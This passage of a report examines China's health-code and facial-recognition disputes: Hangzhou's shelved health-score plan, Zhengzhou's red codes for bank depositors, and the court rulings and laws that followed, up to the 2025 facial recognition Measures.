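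Companies and neighbourhoods would have scores too. CNN's *With the coronavirus under control, this Chinese city wants to score* (2020) reports that a company's score could depend on how much its employees slept and exercised, how many had annual check-ups and how well they controlled chronic diseases. Sun did not say how the city would collect the data, whether residents would have to take part or what a low score would mean for them. The commission called the scheme a "design idea" but planned to finish the project in May or June.

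Officials presented the plan as a public health measure that would "normalize" the code and make it a "firewall" for people's health and immunity, according to Quartz's *Chinese city will use health scores for citizens even after Covid-19*. Global Times' *New health code raises privacy concerns* (2020) adds that they hoped it would become a "citizen companion". The items in the score suggest that they wanted to encourage exercise, sleep and regular check-ups. A private app could pursue this sensible aim without a public ranking or a code for strangers to scan. During the epidemic, a guard had a reason to know whether a visitor might be infectious, but no such reason to know how the visitor had slept.

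### The public reaction

The plan became one of the most discussed topics on the social network Weibo. In a poll there, 86% of about 6,600 users opposed it, according to Sixth Tone's *City’s Plan for Permanent ‘Health Codes’ Sparks Online Backlash*. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figure measures opposition among people following the story, not among Hangzhou residents as a whole. Global Times called opinion mixed and quoted a user who believed the administrators meant well.

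Many critics said medical records are private and nobody else had a right to see them. One asked why the city would collect such information to "build a leaderboard". Some had accepted the original code. CNN reported one user's view that people had no choice during the epidemic but should be able to delete the app afterwards.

Others feared discrimination. TechNode (2020) reports that a Weibo user asked whether the city was preparing to discriminate against sick people, and that 15,000 others liked the comment. A user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu wrote a mock rejection letter from an employer who had checked an applicant's health code and found them unfit for overtime. Users also worried about insurers and marketing firms. The company scores made the fear about jobs more realistic, because an employer could have improved its rank by avoiding people with chronic illnesses.

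The dispute also revived the question of what should happen to the data the city already had. Ma Ce, Guo's lawyer in the park case, told Reuters that users could demand the destruction of data collected to fight the virus once the crisis was over. Ren Xianliang, a member of the national legislature, argued similarly in the Guangdong newspaper Zhujiang Times that the public had given up some of its rights over personal information only temporarily and within limits, and that the authorities should afterwards seal or destroy the data.

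Hangzhou does not appear to have adopted the plan. The target of May or June passed without any reported launch, and later accounts of the code describe no scores or rankings. The city linked the code to residents' electronic health and social security cards, which was a much smaller change. The outcry probably helped stop the rest, but the city is not known to have officially announced that it had dropped the plan or explained why.

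The wider idea of a permanent health code survived. *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps* (Jiang and Zheng, 2023) describes a national aim to give every citizen an electronic health file and a multifunctional health code by 2025. Like Sun's plan, it would use medical records, but the paper mentions no ranking.

### Red codes for bank depositors in Henan

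The best-known misuse of a health code happened in another province, Henan. In April 2022 several rural banks there stopped cash withdrawals, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June many found that their health codes had turned red, often when they scanned a code at a railway station or hotel. Other travellers on the same trip did not get red codes.

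Zhengzhou's discipline authorities found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. 446 of them had scanned codes in Zhengzhou, but the other 871 had not been in the city, so the red codes had nothing to do with exposure to the virus there. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, two senior members of the city's epidemic command centre, as having made the decision. They had two other officials and a manager at a city data company carry it out.

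Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reports that on 22 June the authorities announced punishments for all five officials. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, legal experts said the punishments left open who was liable for the invasion of privacy. Feng (2022) reports new red codes in early July (*Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*).

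State media condemned the officials. Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes* translates several of the commentaries and explains that the abuse was possible because local governments ran their own systems, so an official with someone's identity or phone number might be able to change their colour. This complicates the argument in *Governing with health code* (Sun and Wang, 2022) that national standards for the codes took power away from local authorities. Cities had to follow a common format, but local officials in Zhengzhou still controlled the colours. The companies had given assurances that governments set the rules, but that did not protect users from officials who misused the codes.

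### The end of the code and the fate of its data

China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, and public venues stopped checking codes. The mobile phone companies shut down a separate travel-tracking card that month and erased its data. The health codes did not all end the same way. The South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou merged their codes into other government services, although Beijing promised to remove disease control data promptly.

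In February 2023 Guangdong announced that it would delete data from its health code app. Caixin's *Disable China’s ‘Health Codes' as Soon as Possible* (2023) specifies that the province had closed several of the app's services but that the main code was still running, though some reports took the announcement to cover all the app's COVID data. A few weeks later Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, went further, deleting a billion pieces of personal data and shutting 40 apps, according to Sixth Tone. China Daily reports that the city also brought in outside auditors and notaries to confirm that nobody could restore the data. Guo had asked, without success, for this kind of independent check when he wanted the park to delete his data.

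No comparable deletion is on record for Hangzhou. In 2021 Zhejiang drafted rules that would require public bodies to seal or destroy personal data after an emergency and shut down the related applications, according to South China Morning Post's *Data privacy in China*. But sealed data still exist, and a draft rule is not proof that any data were deleted. In August 2023 Jiang and Zheng could still open the health code apps of all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China, including Zhejiang's. Of the 30 privacy policies they obtained, 22 included a promise to delete or anonymise data after a set period, but only two included a promise to tell third parties to do the same.

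Zha Yunfei, a scholar at Zhejiang University who had discussed the data with local officials, told Caixin that governments might have little incentive to destroy all of it because they hoped to use it in other digital services. Hangzhou may have deleted its records without saying so, but there is no public evidence that it did.

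## The rules that followed and what they owe to the two disputes

### Hangzhou's housing rule

In October 2020, while the Fuyang court was still considering Guo's lawsuit, Hangzhou's legislators took up a new draft of the city's property management regulations. The draft would have stopped property managers from requiring fingerprints or face scans for entry to housing compounds. Du (2020) wrote in *Hangzhou may ban mandatory collection of facial recognition scans in residential communities* that it would be China's first law on the use of facial recognition in such places.

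Du wrote in 2020 that the rule was a draft before the city legislature, and China Daily still called it a draft in May 2021. Xinhua's *Compulsory use of bioinformation prohibited in east China city* (2020), published the same day as Du's article, was therefore wrong to report that the city had already issued it. Elsewhere, Tianjin approved a regulation on 1 December 2020 that bars commercial credit information providers from collecting biometric data, according to Xu and Huang's *Chinese cities ban illegal collection of facial recognition data* (2020).

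The Hangzhou draft covered only housing, so it would not have helped visitors to the park. It also let property managers keep their scanners as long as residents had another way in. The national rules later took the same approach.

### The 2021 judicial interpretation

The judges in Guo's case treated his dispute as a breach of contract. Under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation, in force from 1 August 2021, people can also sue when misuse of their facial information infringes their "personality rights", the Civil Code's term for rights such as privacy that belong to everyone. They do not need a contract with the business.

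China Justice Observer's *SPC Imposes Stricter Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) lists the acts that count as infringement, including illegally scanning faces in public places, failing to disclose how the data will be used, processing faces without the required consent, and letting the data leak. A business is not liable if the processing was necessary in a public health emergency, protected public security, served news reporting in the public interest, or stayed within what the person had reasonably agreed to.

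Under Article 4 of the interpretation, a business cannot use a customer's consent as a defence if it bundled the request with other permissions, forced the customer to agree, or made consent a condition of a service that does not need facial information. Customers can ask a court to strike out a standard term that lets a business use their facial information indefinitely and irrevocably and pass it on.

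Under Article 6, a business that claims to have met the Civil Code's conditions for processing data, or to fall under an exemption, must prove the facts behind its claim. This addresses part of Lao's complaint that the courts had expected Guo to prove what only the park could know. Article 8 lets courts award reasonable lawyers' fees, which makes small claims less expensive to bring. None of this could help Guo, because Article 16 excludes conduct from before August 2021.

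### Gu Cheng's appeal in Tianjin

Article 10 of the interpretation gives residents a protection that the Hangzhou draft had proposed. If a property manager makes face scans the only way into a compound, a resident who objects can ask for another reasonable method, and the court will support the request. A 2022 appeal in Tianjin tested the rule against a defence based on the pandemic.

Gu Cheng lived in a Tianjin residential complex whose manager had introduced entry by facial recognition in February 2020. He had agreed to a scan when he moved in but later objected several times. He sued for deletion of his facial information, written proof of the deletion, another way to enter, and his lawyer's fees. The district court dismissed all his claims. It accepted that a crowded complex needed face scans to control the epidemic and noted that Gu had no evidence of a leak or misuse.

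The Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court reversed that decision on 18 May 2022. It agreed that the company could lawfully scan residents who consented, and that the system had helped against COVID-19. But it found that the company had not proved that any epidemic rule required face scans. It also held that the owners' committee's approval of the system did not entitle the company to refuse Gu an alternative. The court gave the company five days to delete his data and provide another way in, and awarded him the 6,200 yuan he had spent on a lawyer.

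Gu won more than Guo had. The Hangzhou courts ordered deletion because the park had exceeded its agreement or no longer had a use for the data, whereas Gu's objection was enough even though the scanner was still in use. Gu also won a change in how he could enter, which no court gave Guo. But the Tianjin judges did not order written proof of deletion, much as the Hangzhou judges had refused Guo a witness. The ruling applied only to Gu, so his neighbours would have to ask for an alternative themselves.

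### The Personal Information Protection Law

The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Creemers and Webster, 2021) is a full translation. Article 28 classes biometric, health and location data as sensitive personal information, a category that covers the park's photographs and most of what the health code collected. An organisation may process such data only for a specific purpose, when sufficiently necessary, and under strict protection.

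Article 29 requires separate consent, so a business cannot obtain consent to a face scan through its general terms. The business must also explain why it needs the data and how the processing could affect the person, under Article 30. It cannot turn away customers who refuse unless the service requires the data, under Article 16. Article 14 requires the business to ask for consent again if the purpose or method changes, as it did when the park moved from fingerprints to faces.

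Article 47 extends the right to deletion beyond the breaches that the Cybersecurity Law covered. The right also applies when the data have served their purpose, the storage period has ended or the person has withdrawn consent. If deletion is technically difficult, the organisation may keep the data but must stop using them for anything except storage and security. The article does not provide for an outside check.

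Article 26 governs cameras and identification equipment in public places. Creemers and Webster translate its main condition for installing them as "as required to safeguard public security". The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) uses the stricter wording "only when it is necessary", which is closer to the Chinese. Operators must put up clear signs and may not use the images for another purpose without separate consent.

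Article 13 allows processing without consent when it is necessary to respond to a sudden public health incident. This would have covered much of the health code in February 2020. The exception applies only while the processing remains necessary, so it gives officials no basis for keeping the data indefinitely after the emergency ends.

The law also strengthens enforcement. Article 69 makes an organisation pay for harm unless it can prove that it was not at fault, and Article 70 lets prosecutors bring public interest lawsuits over personal information, the kind of lawsuit Guo had wanted in 2019. Article 62 requires the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, to organise the drafting of special rules for facial recognition.

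### The 2025 Measures

Those special rules took more than three years to appear. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, took effect on 1 June 2025. Article 4 requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and the method that least affects people's rights. Before scanning, an organisation must assess the risks (Article 9) and explain its purpose, method, storage period and reasons (Article 5). If it relies on consent, that consent must be separate, voluntary and easy to withdraw (Article 6).

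Article 10 comes closest to the question Guo wanted the courts to answer. An organisation may not make facial recognition the only way to verify identity if another method can achieve the same purpose. People who decline must have a reasonable and convenient alternative. Article 12 adds that nobody may mislead or coerce people into face verification in the name of better service.

Article 8 requires facial information to stay inside the scanning device and off the internet unless the person separately consents or another law provides otherwise. Under Article 15, an organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must file details of its system with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days, but it does not need permission in advance. The regulator's 2023 draft had set the threshold at 10,000, which would have covered many more individual venues.

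Article 2 exempts research and algorithm training from the Measures. The Personal Information Protection Law has no such exemption, so a developer who trains a model on identifiable faces still needs a legal basis. The developer avoids only the additional requirements in the Measures, such as storage on the device and the filing duty. CSET's introduction to its translation calls the exemption a loophole that apparently allows unrestricted use, which is too strong.

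### The park's 2019 gate under these rules

If the park repeated its 2019 conduct today, most of the steps would fail:

| What the park did | 2021 judicial interpretation | 2025 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| April: photographed Guo without mentioning facial recognition | Processing the pictures later for an undisclosed purpose would infringe his rights | Article 5 requires notice before the park runs the pictures through the system |
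| July: texted pass holders to activate face entry | The park must prove separate consent | Article 6 requires separate consent, and Article 9 a prior risk assessment |
| October: staff scanned faces on phones | The park is liable if the data leak | Article 8 bars sending the data over the internet without separate consent or other legal authority |
| October: shut the fingerprint gates and required a face scan | Consent given as the price of entry is no defence | Articles 10 and 12 forbid a compulsory scan where another check would work |

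The last step fails most clearly. The park had been admitting pass holders by fingerprint, so it could hardly argue that face scans were necessary. Guo's long dispute over whether he had agreed to face entry would also matter much less, because the park would have had no consent if he hadn't agreed, and even if he had, he could say that the park got his agreement by threatening to refuse him entry.

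Two steps are less certain. Staff who compare a photograph with a visitor by eye are not using facial recognition technology, so the Measures would not apply to the April pictures until the park loaded them into the new system. Nobody has reported how many face images the park held or whether the staff's phones sent them anywhere.

Article 13 of the Measures allows facial recognition equipment in public places only when public security requires it. The article is probably aimed at cameras that scan whoever passes, which would leave venues free to offer face entry to customers who choose it. If it applied to every ticket gate, it would forbid the park's gate, which was meant to speed up admission. But it would also forbid voluntary scanners, so Article 10 would have little effect at such venues.

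### Would the rules reach a permanent health score?

The housing rule, the judicial interpretation and the 2025 Measures all concern biometric data, so only the general law would apply to the score that Hangzhou proposed in May 2020. The medical records used in the score are sensitive personal information under that law, and its exception for sudden public health incidents would not cover a permanent scheme to encourage sleep and exercise.

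The city could instead claim that it was performing a statutory duty, which does not require consent under Article 13. But Article 34 requires state bodies to follow the powers and procedures set out in "laws or administrative regulations" and to do no more than their duties require. The State Council, the national cabinet, issues administrative regulations, so a city could not meet this condition by passing its own rule. Hangzhou would need a national provision that made it necessary to rank residents by how much they drank, and finding one would be difficult.

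If the score seriously affected residents, for instance in a job application, Article 24 would let them demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone. But the law does not ban health scores. A company could offer a voluntary one if users gave separate consent, and the State Council could authorise a public one.

### Enforcement and state use

Article 18 of the Measures leaves penalties to other laws, mainly Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Regulators first confiscate any unlawful income and order the offender to correct the problem. In ordinary cases, if the offender refuses to comply, they can fine it up to 1 million yuan. In grave cases, the limit is 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. A park that went back to fingerprint entry as soon as an inspector complained would therefore probably not be fined.

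In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies announced a national campaign on personal information that included facial recognition in public places. Organisations that already held the facial data of 100,000 people when the Measures took effect had 30 working days to file, until 14 July 2025. The campaign and the deadline are evidence that regulators took the rules seriously, but they give little indication of how many venues changed their gates.

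Li and Zhou (2026) report in *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection* that on 17 June 2026 a standards committee released a draft revision of the voluntary standard on personal information. They expect the draft to influence enforcement.

The rules restrain the police much less than they restrain businesses. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies, but Article 35 lets them withhold notice when telling people would impede their duties. Cameras in public places must be for public security, which is the police's own field. The Ministry of Public Security also helped write the 2025 Measures, and police help supervise compliance with them.

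Lawmakers and scholars had asked for tighter limits. In Caixin's *Lawmakers Say China’s Proposed Rules on Facial Recognition Are Too Vague* (2020), the legislator Lü Wei criticised the draft law because it did not specify whether public cameras would need official approval or who would give it. Wang Xixin, a law professor at Peking University, wanted a full chapter on data collection by the state. The final law has a five-article section on that subject, and Article 26, which covers public cameras, sets out no approval procedure.

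When a state body breaks the law, Article 68 requires its superiors or the regulators to order a correction and discipline those responsible, but it provides no fine for the body itself. The law was already in force when Zhengzhou officials gave bank depositors red codes in June 2022, and discipline authorities handled that case. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told VICE in 2020 that public security would take precedence over privacy "when push comes to shove", and little in the final text contradicts him.

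### How much the disputes influenced the rules

Guo's influence is clearest in the Hangzhou housing rule. Caixin's *East China Internet Hub Mulls Ban on Facial Recognition in Residential Areas* (2020) reports that the draft discussed at a public hearing on 9 October 2020 had no clause on facial recognition. Guo criticised it there for lacking privacy rules and cited a recent outcry against property managers who had installed scanners during the pandemic. By the end of the month, the draft had a clause on facial recognition. Guo's lawyer, Ma Ce, told VICE that Guo was instrumental in promoting it.

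Ma is sympathetic to Guo, but the order of events supports Ma's account. Residents' complaints might have persuaded the city without Guo, so he may only have hastened the change. The court's reasoning could not have played a part, because the Fuyang judgment came a month later. The lawsuit probably helped by making Guo well known.

The argument for influence on the Personal Information Protection Law is weaker. According to Caixin's *The Fight Over China's Law to Protect Personal Data* (2020), the State Council had been studying the subject since 2003, and work on a single statute began in 2017. The legislature published the first draft on 21 October 2020, again before the Fuyang judgment, and it already contained the rule on cameras in public places. The judgment therefore could not have influenced that draft, but news coverage of the lawsuit, which had begun a year earlier, could have.

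Guo told Caixin that the draft was an improvement but too vague, and suggested a licensing system and more detailed rules for public venues. Caixin does not describe this as a formal submission to the legislature. The law firm Han Kun noted that the second draft, published in April 2021, strengthened the duties on facial recognition. Guo welcomed the draft's instruction to the Cyberspace Administration to write special rules. He did not get a licensing system, even though Cao Jianming, a vice-chairman of the legislature's standing committee, had also called for special administrative permission. The 2025 Measures instead impose a filing duty, which is much weaker.

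Journalists often linked Guo to the law. China Daily wrote that people had used his case to promote the drafting of rules on personal information. Wu (2021), in *NPC deputy calls for stronger personal data protection law*, used Guo's story to introduce the legislative proposals of a deputy, Zhang Tianren. Zhang had first submitted a proposal in 2017 and added faces and fingerprints in 2021. Guo's case may have influenced that addition, but Wu does not quote Zhang citing the lawsuit as a reason.

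Other scandals pushed lawmakers in the same direction. In 2016 a student in Shandong died of a heart attack after fraudsters who had obtained her data swindled her out of nearly 10,000 yuan. In March 2021 CCTV exposed face scanning in shops, many of them run by the bathroom brand Kohler. The Supreme People's Court cited those shops when it explained its interpretation that July, according to China Daily.

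Garrigues' *China’s Supreme People’s Court sets rules for facial recognition technology* adds that the interpretation drew on recent practice in the Chinese courts. Guo's was the best-known case of that kind, and the limits on forced consent deal with the point his judges had avoided. His lawsuit therefore probably contributed to the interpretation, though the shops seem to have been the more immediate reason. Guo told Sixth Tone in April 2021 that the suit's legal impact looked much smaller than he had expected.

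The outcry over the health score had even less visible effect on national law. In March 2021, *Draft law protects personal information in internet era* (Cao, 2021) connected the health code with the draft's exception for public health emergencies. The code's usefulness thus became an argument for allowing data collection, and the exception would have been needed even if no one had proposed a permanent score.

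China Daily reports that Li Wei, a legislator, asked how long pandemic data should be kept, and that Feng Dan, a deputy, objected that no rules required their deletion. The final law gave people a general right to deletion but set no deadline for health code records. RADII's *Major Chinese City Pushes Back Against Widespread Facial Recognition* mentioned the health code backlash alongside the Hangzhou housing rule, but that is a journalist's comparison. No official is on record citing the backlash as a reason for any of these rules.
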